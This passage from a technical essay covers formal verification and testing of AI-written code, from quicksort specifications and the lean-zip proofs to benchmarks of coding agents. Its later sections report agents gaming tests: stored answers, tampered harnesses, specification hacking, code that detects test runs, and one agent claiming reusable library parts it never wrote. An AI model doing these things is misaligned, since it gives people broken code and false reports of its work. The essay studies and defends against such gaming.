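The usual remedy is to require the same elements in the output as in the input, but that phrase has two meanings. If it only means that every number in one list also occurs somewhere in the other, the empty list no longer passes. The faulty quicksort that turns [3, 1, 3, 2] into [1, 2, 3] still does, and a verifier could prove it correct. The specification has to count the copies:

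```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies of each item does. The two postconditions together determine the output but don't limit running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one would therefore pass, even though twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion orders.

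A precondition can also exclude the inputs that expose a fault. If the specification requires the input list to have no repeated numbers, the faulty quicksort is correct on every list it has to handle. The verifier will check that verified callers obey this rule, but unverified code can still pass the function lists with repeated numbers.

### Proving the quicksort

A property test could check these same two postconditions by drawing random lists and looking at each result. A proof works through the function's instructions. The quicksort calls itself on shorter lists, so the proof assumes that it sorts all shorter lists correctly and tries to show that it then sorts the current one:

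1. If the list is empty, so is the output, and both postconditions hold.
2. Otherwise the function picks a pivot, sorts the smaller and the larger numbers separately, and puts the pivot between them. Both groups are in order by assumption, so the whole output is in order.
3. Each number smaller than the pivot occurs as often in the output as in the input, because the function collected every copy. The same is true of the larger numbers.
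4. The pivot occurs once in the output, so it must also occur exactly once in the input. Nothing guarantees this.

The attempt fails at step 4 even if nobody generates a list with a repeated number. A property test that drew ten numbers at a time from all 32-bit integers and checked 1,000 lists a second would need about 26 hours on average to find the fault. Once the programmer changes the function to keep every copy of the pivot, the last step works too, and the proof covers lists of any length.

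A failed proof doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Dafny method that searches an array from left to right for a number x. The verifier needs proof annotations as well as the code and its specification. The most important annotation here is a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. In this example, the invariant is that x does not occur in the positions searched so far.

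The verifier checks that the invariant is true before the search begins and that each step keeps it true. It can then prove that x isn't in the array if the search reaches the end. Without the invariant, it would reject a correct program, and the programmer would have to work out whether to change the code or the annotations.

Dafny and Verus turn the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a person or a model builds the proof step by step and a small program called the kernel checks it. A solver saves a lot of work when it succeeds. But ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's account of trying Lean, warns that solvers can easily run for hours with no sign of whether they will finish. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*,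 adds that solver-based proofs often break after small edits. He created both Lean and the solver Z3, which Verus uses.

### From finding inputs to writing specifications

Before a proof can replace generated inputs, someone has to write the specification, and a person or a program has to produce the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes these as the two bottlenecks of formal verification. Producing the proof used to take too much work for most software. According to ImperialViolet, the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

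Language models have made some proofs very cheap. ImperialViolet's author wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a common compression format. One of its functions builds a lookup table for turning bits into symbols. The format's documentation includes three sample tables, which he used as unit tests. He also wanted a theorem about every table the function can build, with four parts:

- The table has the right size.
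- Each symbol has the right number of entries.
- No entry leads outside the table.
- For each symbol in use and each entry in the table, exactly one of the symbol's entries leads there.

Several models could prove this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite part of the function first, because its original style was hard to reason about.

The theorem applies only if the function returns a table. A function that rejected every request would therefore satisfy it but fail all three unit tests. A few ordinary tests can thus protect against a vacuous specification.

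The kernel can check a proof that no person has read, but only a person can check that the theorem expresses what somebody wanted. Specifications can be long. Ma and colleagues report a median of 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. In SWE-Proof, which uses real issues from Python projects, the median is 117 lines, with eight postconditions. Tan mentions that expert mathematicians needed a month to translate the statement of one difficult theorem into Lean, before anyone proved it.

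In the expense application, even a short rule like "users see only their own expenses" needs an exception when it is specified formally. The application sends expenses over $50 to a manager, who has to see them to approve them. Someone also has to decide whether the manager can still see the expense a year later.

Pant recommends trying a specification on concrete examples before writing any code. For the input [3, 1, 3, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3, 3] and reject [1, 2, 3] and the empty list. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, then proving that a faster program always gives the same answers. This works better for calculations than for access rules, where the hard part is often deciding what the right answer is.

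### How often models succeed

Models have improved quickly at Dafny. *AxDafny* (2026), which describes an agent for writing verified programs, lists 50.6% on DafnyBench for a 2024 system that adds missing annotations, while a later system called DafnyPro reached about 86%. Writing the program as well as its proof is harder. These are some results from 2026:

| System | Benchmark | Language | Tasks verified |
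|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | DafnyBench, tasks kept out of training | Dafny | 93.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | SWE-Proof, tasks kept out of training | Python, with the verifier Nagini | 100% |
| *AxDafny* | Programming contest problems of medium difficulty | Dafny | 52% |
| Tan | Pilot set from the Vericoding benchmark | Lean | 69.2% |
| Tan | VERINA, tasks not previously solved | Lean | 7 of 42 |

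The benchmarks differ too much for the table to rank the systems. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters, using the verifier's reports to reward partial progress. Before this training, the models verified 66.1% of the DafnyBench tasks and 56.3% of the SWE-Proof tasks. Rewarding only complete proofs gave 71.0% on DafnyBench.

The 100% on SWE-Proof refers to proofs about a separate Python model of the behaviour that the fix should produce, not to fixes in the real project. When the agent also had to repair the project, its patches passed the withheld tests for 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6% before training.

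Another gap is that a proof of correct answers doesn't require a program to be fast. *AxDafny* reports that when the researchers translated the 52 verified contest programs into Python and ran them on the contest's own tests, only six passed. Another 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory. None failed with a wrong answer, as one would hope after a proof, although those that ran out of time may not have finished every test. The translation into Python may also have made the programs slower.

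Tan got his Lean results without further training of the model. On the pilot set, the model solved 46.2% of the tasks by repairing its own proofs directly. Breaking each task into smaller goals and adding a component that revised the proofs raised this to 69.2%. Preliminary results on tasks from curve25519-dalek, a real cryptography library, were weak.

The choice of language considerably affects how well models write verified code. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares models on the same classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and finds that they do best in Dafny. In Verus they kept making syntax errors, probably because the code has to follow both Rust's strict rules and the verifier's own. In Lean they often cited theorems that don't exist.

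Models can also speed up much larger proofs when an expert guides them. Slides on Lean's website describe how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data. The work took 39,000 lines of Lean and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

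In both Ma's and Tan's work, the specification came with the task. Some of the models Tan trained learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs therefore holds only if the specification is sound.

### The lean-zip theorem

In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used C compression library, to Lean. De Moura says a general-purpose model with no special training in proof produced the result, lean-zip, with minimal human guidance. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved the main properties, and began work on a faster version and a proof that the two are equivalent. Pant reports that the conversion took about a week and produced 32,000 lines of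 proof.

The main theorem concerns a round trip. In simplified notation:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if data is smaller than 1 GiB

The theorem holds for every compression level. The size limit exists because Claude's proof bounds the number of steps a computation may take. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. A later version lets the decompressor's caller choose the limit and requires only that the original data fit within it. Larger data may well survive the round trip too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

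The theorem would also hold for a pair of functions that return their input unchanged, without compressing it, or for a compressor and decompressor that use a private format no other program can read. De Moura reports that Claude also proved round trips for raw DEFLATE, the compression method inside zlib, and for the gzip file format. Like other round-trip properties, these theorems could hold even if lean-zip's compressor and decompressor misread the standard in the same way.

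The library also has proofs about Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and about the CRC32 checksum. Standard formats use both, but a file can still combine correct components incorrectly. Lean-zip also passes zlib's tests, which is separate evidence that it can exchange files with other programs. De Moura says the tests confirmed that the two libraries behave the same, but they can confirm this only for the cases they include.

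A theorem about the standard format needs a formal version of the standard. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq, another proof assistant, and proved that a compressor and decompressor were inverses. Nobody can prove that a formal version matches the English document it came from, and Senjak describes this one as "well-tested".

The round-trip theorems also do not cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce. A decompressor often receives damaged or malicious files, and a fuzzer can generate many of both.

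### 105,823,818 fuzzing runs

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on a researcher's blog, To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how he gave lean-zip to another Claude agent to attack. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the option of using the original C library. He worried that an agent that knew about the proofs would give up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the decompressors and the code that opens ZIP archives. It used AFL++ with sanitizers and other memory checkers, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated past attacks on zlib. The 105,823,818 runs produced four crashing inputs but no memory fault in lean-zip's own code. The campaign exposed two faults, one in lean-zip's archive parser and the other in Lean's runtime:

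| | Denial of service | Buffer overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Lean-zip's archive parser | Lean's runtime, written in C++ |
| Trigger | A 156-byte ZIP file that claims to contain several exabytes | A 156-byte ZIP file that claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes |
| Effect | The program runs out of memory and stops | The program writes data past the end of a 23-byte buffer |
| Cause | Missing specification | Fault in the trusted base |

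Claude had not proved anything about the archive parser, which reads the claimed size from the file and requests that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the claimed size with the size of the file. A specification could have required the parser never to request more data than the file contains. The proof would then have failed at the line that requests the memory, but somebody would have had to think of the rule.

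The buffer overflow came from the trusted base, the software that a proof assumes to be correct. For a Lean program this includes the compiler, the proof checker and the runtime, which manages memory and files while the program runs. When a program requests an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes to store information about the array. If the program requests 2^64 − 1 bytes, the total is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, then reads in as much of the file as it can, writing past the end of the reserved memory.

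More theorems about lean-zip would not have prevented this, because they all would have assumed a working runtime. The fault also affected other Lean programs. Lean (2026) fixed it in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, and added overflow checks to similar calculations. An impossible request now causes an out-of-memory error.

The proof checker is better protected than the runtime. Lean's kernel is small, and programmers have written independent versions of it in several languages, so if one accepts a bad proof, another may reject it. Slides on Lean's website describe Dafny's trusted base as "vast" by comparison, though Lean's developers have an interest in that comparison. Extra kernels would not have exposed the overflow, because they check proofs and not the code that runs the finished program.

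The proofs may only partly explain the clean result for lean-zip's own code. Lean normally prevents a program from reading outside an array, even if no one has proved the program correct. The archive parser had no theorems, and the fuzzers found no memory fault in its code either. The fuzzers also checked only for crashes and similar failures, so they would have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing.

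### Earlier verified systems

CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning, shows the same division between proved and unproved code. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it with Csmith, their random program generator. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! notes that they found bugs in the unverified front end, which reads the C source, but none in the verified optimisation passes. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, because most of the bugs that random testing finds in ordinary compilers are in the optimisers.

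In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues studied three formally verified distributed systems, which coordinate work across several computers. By reading code and running tests, they found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. The faults came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. The researchers then built a tool to test those boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 faults automatically. Because the proofs already covered the code inside each system, the tests could focus on a small part of the code.

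Amazon combines proof and testing in Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. According to Pant, the production version is written in Rust, and the specification is a working model in Lean. One requirement is that Cedar must deny any request that a policy forbids, even if another policy permits it. Every night, Amazon runs about 100 million random requests through both the production version and the model and compares the answers. It releases a new version only if they agree.

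These tests could still miss a rare disagreement between the Rust code and the model. But they avoid the oracle problem, because the model supplies the right answer to every request. An expense application could use the same arrangement on a much smaller scale. A short formal model would specify who may see each expense, and random tests would check the pages the application displays against it.

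## Code fitted to the checks

A coding agent usually runs the available tests many times while it works and stops when they all pass. The feedback is useful, but it means the agent keeps adjusting the program to suit those particular tests. This can happen even if someone else wrote the tests and the agent can change only the code.

### Failing, fitting and tampering

Suppose a company has 80 tests for the expense application's export feature. The agent can see and run 40 of them, and the company holds back the rest. The finished program passes every visible test but fails ten of the held-out ones.

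This could be an honest failure to generalise, of the kind human programmers also make. The agent wrote a general export routine, but no visible test had a line break in a description, so nothing revealed that the routine mishandles line breaks.

The agent may instead have fitted the program to the visible tests. In the crudest case, the program detects the test data and returns stored answers. In a milder case, it handles only the situations that occur in those tests.

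The agent may instead have tampered with the test software so that a failing test counts as passed. The company can usually rule this out by running its own clean copy of the visible tests, unless the program interferes with the test software while the tests run.

Somebody has to read the code to tell whether a failure is an honest mistake or the result of fitting. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists signs of fitting, such as constants that match the expected results, branches that apply only to the test inputs, and code that checks whether a test is running. It uses the record of the agent's work only as supporting evidence. That seems right, because an agent that copies a tax rate from a test into the program may have copied the correct rate.

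### SpecBench: features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far visible tests can overstate a program's quality. It has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, an average of 59 visible tests that each cover a single feature, and an average of 93 held-out tests that combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check table joins and row grouping separately, while a held-out test uses both in one query.

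The combinations add no requirements beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both the visible and held-out tests. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

Agents using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex achieved near-perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores were often far lower. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two scores was between 43 and 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. The gap grew with the size of the reference program. For the worst tenth of runs, it rose by 27 or 28 points (the paper gives both figures) with each tenfold increase in lines of code. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), so a small program can have a large gap.

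Four programs illustrate what can lie behind a good visible score:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers, submitted as a C compiler | 97% | 0% |
| Genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The first was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs and outputs. The agent had obtained the outputs by running the test programs through GCC. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the software managing the run kept the version with the best visible score, which was the table.

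More search therefore doesn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of generating and selecting versions, and the gap persisted throughout the runs and sometimes grew. In their earlier experiments on code for graphics chips, the gap between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved on the real one grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. They also asked models to review their own work for signs of gaming. The best settings reduced the rate of gaming on the graphics tasks from 79% to about 60%, but one of those settings raised it from 44% to 65% on another benchmark.

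### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming. This is partly reasonable, since gaming doesn't have to be deliberate, but some gap would appear even if the agent had never seen the tests.

If each feature of a program works 97% of the time, independently of the others, a test of one feature passes 97% of the time. A test that needs five features passes only 86% of the time (0.97^5), and one that needs ten passes 74% of the time. These gaps of 11 and 23 points appear even though nobody has fitted the code to the tests. Larger programs have more features to combine, so the gap would also tend to grow with program size.

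A gap of 45 points is hard to explain with this simple model, because it would take more than 20 features per test. But the faults in these databases and compilers weren't independent. In the database that scored 35%, the grouping routine could not find columns that the joining routine had added, so every query that used both failed. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. In the samples of programs they inspected, deliberate exploits were rare, and unconnected features and missed edge cases were much more common.

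They also tried showing agents some tests of combinations. The gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do that work once the tests covered it. But the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points, and the gap on several other tasks barely changed, which suggests that those agents had trouble with the work itself.

The gap is therefore a better measure of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. A developer deciding whether to release the program needs to know how large the overstatement is, whatever its cause.

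A small gap doesn't show that a program is correct, either. Most of the points that Claude's C compiler lost on the held-out tests were for accepting invalid programs. It passed over 97% of the combination tests that used valid programs, yet Csmith had exposed many miscompilations in it. Half of the 299 held-out tests came from GCC's torture suite, which the compiler's agents had used during development, so those tests weren't held out for this compiler.

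### A finished demonstration and an unused library

Held-out tests can also miss the problem if they check the wrong thing. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild an existing data table for web pages as a reusable library in a different framework. The researchers' 222 browser tests could reach the library only through a demonstration page that used it.

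In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. They delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs they could run the tests as often as they liked, but learned only each test's name and result. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. In the twelfth, the agent never ran the tests and scored 161.

In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or resizing columns, directly into the demonstration page. The library's version of that behaviour was either unused or missing. One agent reported finishing the component's reusable parts, but it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

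The code contained no stored answers and the demonstration worked, so more browser tests of the same kind would also have passed. The researchers found the problem by examining the delivered code. They confirmed it by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests, which is mutation testing with one large mutant. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. In another, 12 of them failed, as they should when a page uses the library.

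Six of the 12 runs included an instruction to treat the tests as an aid, not the goal. Claude kept its library in use in all three of its runs with this instruction. GPT-5.5 ran the tests in two of its runs with the instruction and did not keep its library in use in either. The study covered 18 runs of a single task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

### EvilGenie: held-out tests against a model judge

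*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found held-out tests much less useful than SpecBench suggests. The researchers gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems, with up to ten minutes for each, in a folder where the agent could read and edit the test files. For each problem they held back a random 30% of the tests, up to ten. They also had language models read the finished programs and judge whether the agent had gamed the tests, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

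The table covers the 145 problems whose tests agreed with the problem description:

| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Stored answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Shortcut that suits many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

The shortcuts in the last row might solve small inputs properly and return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call these shortcuts misaligned but not clearly gaming, because they could be an agent's best effort at a problem it can't solve.

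Agents stored answers much more often on the other nine problems, whose tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the description. Codex did so on four of them, Claude on three and Gemini on two. Mistakes in the tests can push agents towards gaming them, because an honest solution may be unable to pass.

These models date from 2025. In further runs with a common set of tools, gaming became rarer in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but there was no clear trend across all companies. The researchers can't rule out that the gaming has only moved to harder tasks.

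In the main experiment, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven had gamed the tests, three used shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three other shortcuts, written by Claude, also passed the held-out tests. GPT-5, acting as judge, caught every confirmed case on the 145 problems and raised one false alarm. However, people checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged, so a few cases may have gone undetected.

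The results for held-out tests probably differ partly because the researchers chose the tests differently. EvilGenie's visible and held-out tests are random samples from the same collection. If 0 is the right answer to most of the large inputs in that collection, a program that always guesses 0 does well on both sets. SpecBench's researchers deliberately made the held-out tests different from the visible ones.

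The programs also differ in size. A model can read a whole contest solution and compare it with a one-page problem, but it would struggle much more with a 50,000-line compiler. Gabor and colleagues expect judging to be harder on large projects and cite the ImpossibleBench benchmark, where judges did substantially worse on real repositories than on contest problems. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that ImpossibleBench's tests contradict their specifications, so a model can pass them only by taking a shortcut.

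The two studies also have different aims. EvilGenie counts the four honest failures as false alarms because its purpose is to detect gaming. For someone who wants a working program, they are real faults that the held-out tests caught. It makes sense to use held-out tests to decide whether to accept a program and a judge to investigate how it passed.

### How often a training run shows such behaviour

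During training, the test result is the reward, so a model can learn to repeat a shortcut that passes the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to examine runs in which a model was learning to repair real software. The team had already removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where the task didn't need it.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Share of those runs that passed |
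|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the repair to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the actual solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the test oracle | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Most of these behaviours were associated with a success rate below the model's overall 60.0%. Only retrieving the solution was associated with a much higher one. The Qwen Team takes the lower rates as a sign that its precautions had removed much of the behaviours' advantage, but the model may instead have turned to them mainly when a task was going badly. Some of the listed actions are suspicious but don't prove that the model cheated, since programmers also search a project's history for good reasons.

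The team then added a monitor that examined the model's commands, network use and edits during training, and reduced the reward for suspicious runs. After each stage, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the model used a flagged shortcut to solve 28.57% of tasks without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share of tasks it solved without a flagged shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

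The paper's introduction attributes this improvement to both the monitor and a quality judge, an agent that removes training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. The published comparison varies only the monitor, so it can't show how much the judge contributed.

The pass rate for flagged and unflagged solutions combined fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. Anyone who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. But the monitor that guided the training also decided which solutions to flag, so any shortcut the model had learned to hide from it would count as a proper solution. An independent review of some unflagged solutions would help to show whether this happened.

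Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) report a similar reduction using a monitor that reads a small model's internal activity while it writes code. The strongest penalties cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%. They recommend training the monitor on failed attempts as well as successful ones, because the coding model's training should discourage a shortcut even when it doesn't work. In 150 of their runs with read-only tests, the program contained a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, much like Claude's shortcuts in EvilGenie.

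### Full reward from weak specifications

A formal proof covers every input, so a model rewarded for proved code can't earn the reward by storing answers to particular inputs. It can still write the easiest program that satisfies the specification. If the specification only requires sorted output, for example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Tan saw this happen when he trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Dafny programs. Each task had a description in ordinary language and a formal specification. A program earned the full reward if Dafny verified it and a tenth of that if it only compiled. The software compared each program's specification with the original, so the model could not weaken the conditions. The average reward on tasks outside the training set rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum.

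Tan looked closely at the model's answers to five tasks. One was a packing problem whose specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model wrote a program that returned 0, which Dafny correctly verified. Another specification defined a helper function that calculated the area of a farm and required the program to give the same result, so the model wrote a program that called the helper.

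Only the first of these programs is wrong. The second calls an existing function that gives the right answer, as a sensible programmer would, and it would satisfy a user who only wants the area of the farm. Tan counts both as specification hacking because he wanted to train the model to write and prove algorithms, and calling an existing function doesn't teach it to do either.

Testing on new tasks did not expose the weakness, because many of those tasks had similar flaws. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate specifications from a wider collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. With these, the reward on tasks outside the training set peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from gaming, because the filter also removed easy tasks and Tan changed the format of the answers.

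Weak tests can also reward code that is wrong by accident. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about 105 generated tests per task. Under the weaker tests, the main model earned rewards for 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. An audit confirmed real bugs in 48% of them.

Zhang found no sign that the model had learned to seek out gaps in the tests. The share of false rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained model had already produced the same wrong answers. With the weaker tests, performance on new tasks ended only 0.2 percentage points lower. These results may not hold for larger models or for training longer than Zhang's 400 steps. Still, a wrong program with a full score isn't enough to show that a model has learned to cheat.

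### What fresh inputs change

The table of stored answers in SpecBench worked because the visible tests stayed the same. A sorting test could instead draw new lists of ten digits after the agent has finished. There are ten billion such lists, so a program with a million stored answers would cover only one in 10,000.

The inputs must be varied enough. There are only 111 lists of at most two digits, so a program could store the answers in a short table. The generator also needs a new seed, the number that determines which "random" inputs it produces. Developers often fix the seed so that they can reproduce a failure, but then every run uses the same thousand inputs and the agent can adjust the program to them. The developer can choose a new seed for the final run and record it, which keeps failures reproducible. The 3/n bound also requires that the inputs be drawn after the last change to the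 program.

New inputs don't help if the property is too weak. Gabor and colleagues mention that GenProg, an older program that repaired code by simulated evolution, once got a sorting program to pass its test by making it return an empty list. The test checked only the order of the output, so no new input would have exposed the fault.

New seeds don't help with inputs that the generator never produces, either. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), GPT-5.5 had to write fast code for an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The test generator produced only positive numbers, so the correct output was always identical to the input. The model's code recognised the test set-up and returned the input without computing anything, which made it appear 374 times faster than the standard version. A new seed would have produced more positive numbers and the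 same result. The program had a proper routine for other inputs, which the paper cites as evidence that the shortcut was deliberate.

The same program also behaved differently under test, as did others in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), where checks flagged 589 submissions (14.5%). In 1.6% of submissions, the code calculated the right results during the correctness check, then replayed stored results during the speed measurement. Another 3.3% replaced the benchmark's timing functions. The largest group, 6.4%, calculated with less precision than the task required and relied on the checker's tolerance for small errors. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that such a tolerance occasionally let through a stored result for a different input.

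| Weakness that fresh inputs leave | Seen in AI models or agents? |
|---|---|
| The property or specification is too weak | Yes, in Tan's training runs |
| The generator misses a region | Yes, GPT-5.5 exploited one |
| The code recognises a test set-up | Yes, in code for graphics chips |
| The code recognises a fuzzer or property-testing tool in an ordinary application | Conjecture |

The examples from graphics chips come from speed contests, where doing less work directly raises the score. An agent that builds an expense application has less to gain by recognising a test run. None of these studies reports an agent that recognised a fuzzer or a tool such as Hypothesis and changed the program's behaviour to suit it. TestJack's audit looks for code that detects tests, but the presence of this item on its checklist doesn't show how often such code occurs.

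To protect speed tests from code fitted to them, *CANN Bench* (2026) separates public from hidden cases, can refresh the inputs, and gives credit for speed only when it has validated the output and can attribute the measured time to the submitted code.

### Keeping combinations back

Held-out combinations of features are worth adding to fresh inputs because they test whether features that work separately also work together. For the expense application, one test could edit an expense, add a line break to its description, export the file and read it back. Ten features have 45 pairs and 20 have 190, so writing a test for every pair soon becomes tedious. A stateful property test can generate such sequences of steps automatically, with a new seed each time.

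Hiding the test files is not enough, because the agent can also learn from the results of held-out tests. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), a study of agents that rebuild existing applications, an agent could rerun the held-out tests, and the failure messages revealed the exact expected text. Even pass and fail results reveal some information if the agent can request them repeatedly, so the developer should run these tests rarely and report as little as possible. If the agent needs a detailed failure message to repair a fault, that test is no longer held out and the developer has to write a replacement.

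### Fuzzing the verifier first

The owners of a check can test it before any agent does. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates deliberately wrong answers and counts how many a verifier accepts. He does this for maths answers, requests to software tools and small Python programs, each time comparing a verifier with bugs planted in it to a stricter one.

The faulty code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. When it stopped counting printed text as a correct result, it accepted 26. With hidden tests added, it accepted none. If the wrong programs were independent draws, the 3/n rule would put the remaining acceptance rate for programs of that kind below about 3%. That bound would not apply to other kinds of wrong program.

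The high initial rate reflects the bugs Ray planted, so it isn't an estimate for verifiers in general. But he also tried existing tools, including math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong under his rules, all of which mentioned the right number without giving it as the final answer. A stricter verifier accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct answers, but it could read only 76% of all 100, compared with 90% for math-verify. A stricter verifier could therefore reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats.

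Zhang's audit finds weak tests in a similar way, but uses a model's ordinary mistakes instead of deliberately wrong answers. Before training, he sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and noted which passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These solutions predicted fairly well which tasks would later give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80).

Trying a few programs that do no real work, such as ones that return zero, an empty list or their input unchanged, is a useful first test of a formal specification. If the verifier accepts one of them on a task that needs a real calculation, the specification is too weak. A program that returns zero would have exposed the weak specification in Tan's packing task before the model started on it.

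## Checks weakened by the agent that writes them

SpecBench and EvilGenie gave agents tests that somebody else had written. In ordinary work, a user often asks one agent for both the program and its tests, and the agent can then succeed, deliberately or by accident, by writing tests that are easy to pass. A pass looks the same to the user whether the test is strict or weak, so the user has to read the test to tell.

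### Tests that almost anything passes

Suppose the agent that wrote the expense application's export routine also writes a property test for it. The test requires only that the routine return text without raising an exception. The faulty routine would pass, and so would one that always returned an empty file.

A good property still misses a fault if the input generator is too narrow to trigger it, as happened in many of the failed attempts on PBT-Bench. Those agents earned credit only for tests that failed on the faulty library, so the narrow generators lost them points and were presumably mistakes. An agent that earns credit for passing tests has an incentive to write the same narrow generators.

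Inspecting the generator's output can reveal the problem. If 1,000 generated descriptions include no line break, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share that contain one. A test run of 200 inputs would then have less than an even chance of including a description with a line break.

An agent can also copy the program's current output into the tests as the expected result. As with the $50 approval rule, such tests can get a high mutation score while requiring faulty behavior, so a reviewer has to check where each expected value came from.

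### Agents' tests in real pull requests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier study by the same researchers of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project. The study compared 6,582 pull requests that developers wrote with agents and 3,122 that showed no sign of an agent. The two groups included tests about equally often (42.9% and 40.0%). When code and tests changed together, the odds of adding tests were 1.79 times as high in the agent-supported pull requests, while the human-authored ones more often modified or deleted existing tests.

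The agents therefore did not stand out for deleting tests, but these counts can't show whether a change weakened a test. People delete tests for features they have removed, and an agent can weaken a test by loosening a single comparison.

Agents also often add tests that don't increase the coverage of the code they changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. When an agent changed both code and tests, its tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. The Python projects' existing tests ran only 27% of the lines that agents had changed, so there was plenty of room for improvement. A test that adds no coverage may still be useful if it checks a result more carefully.

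### Silenced warnings

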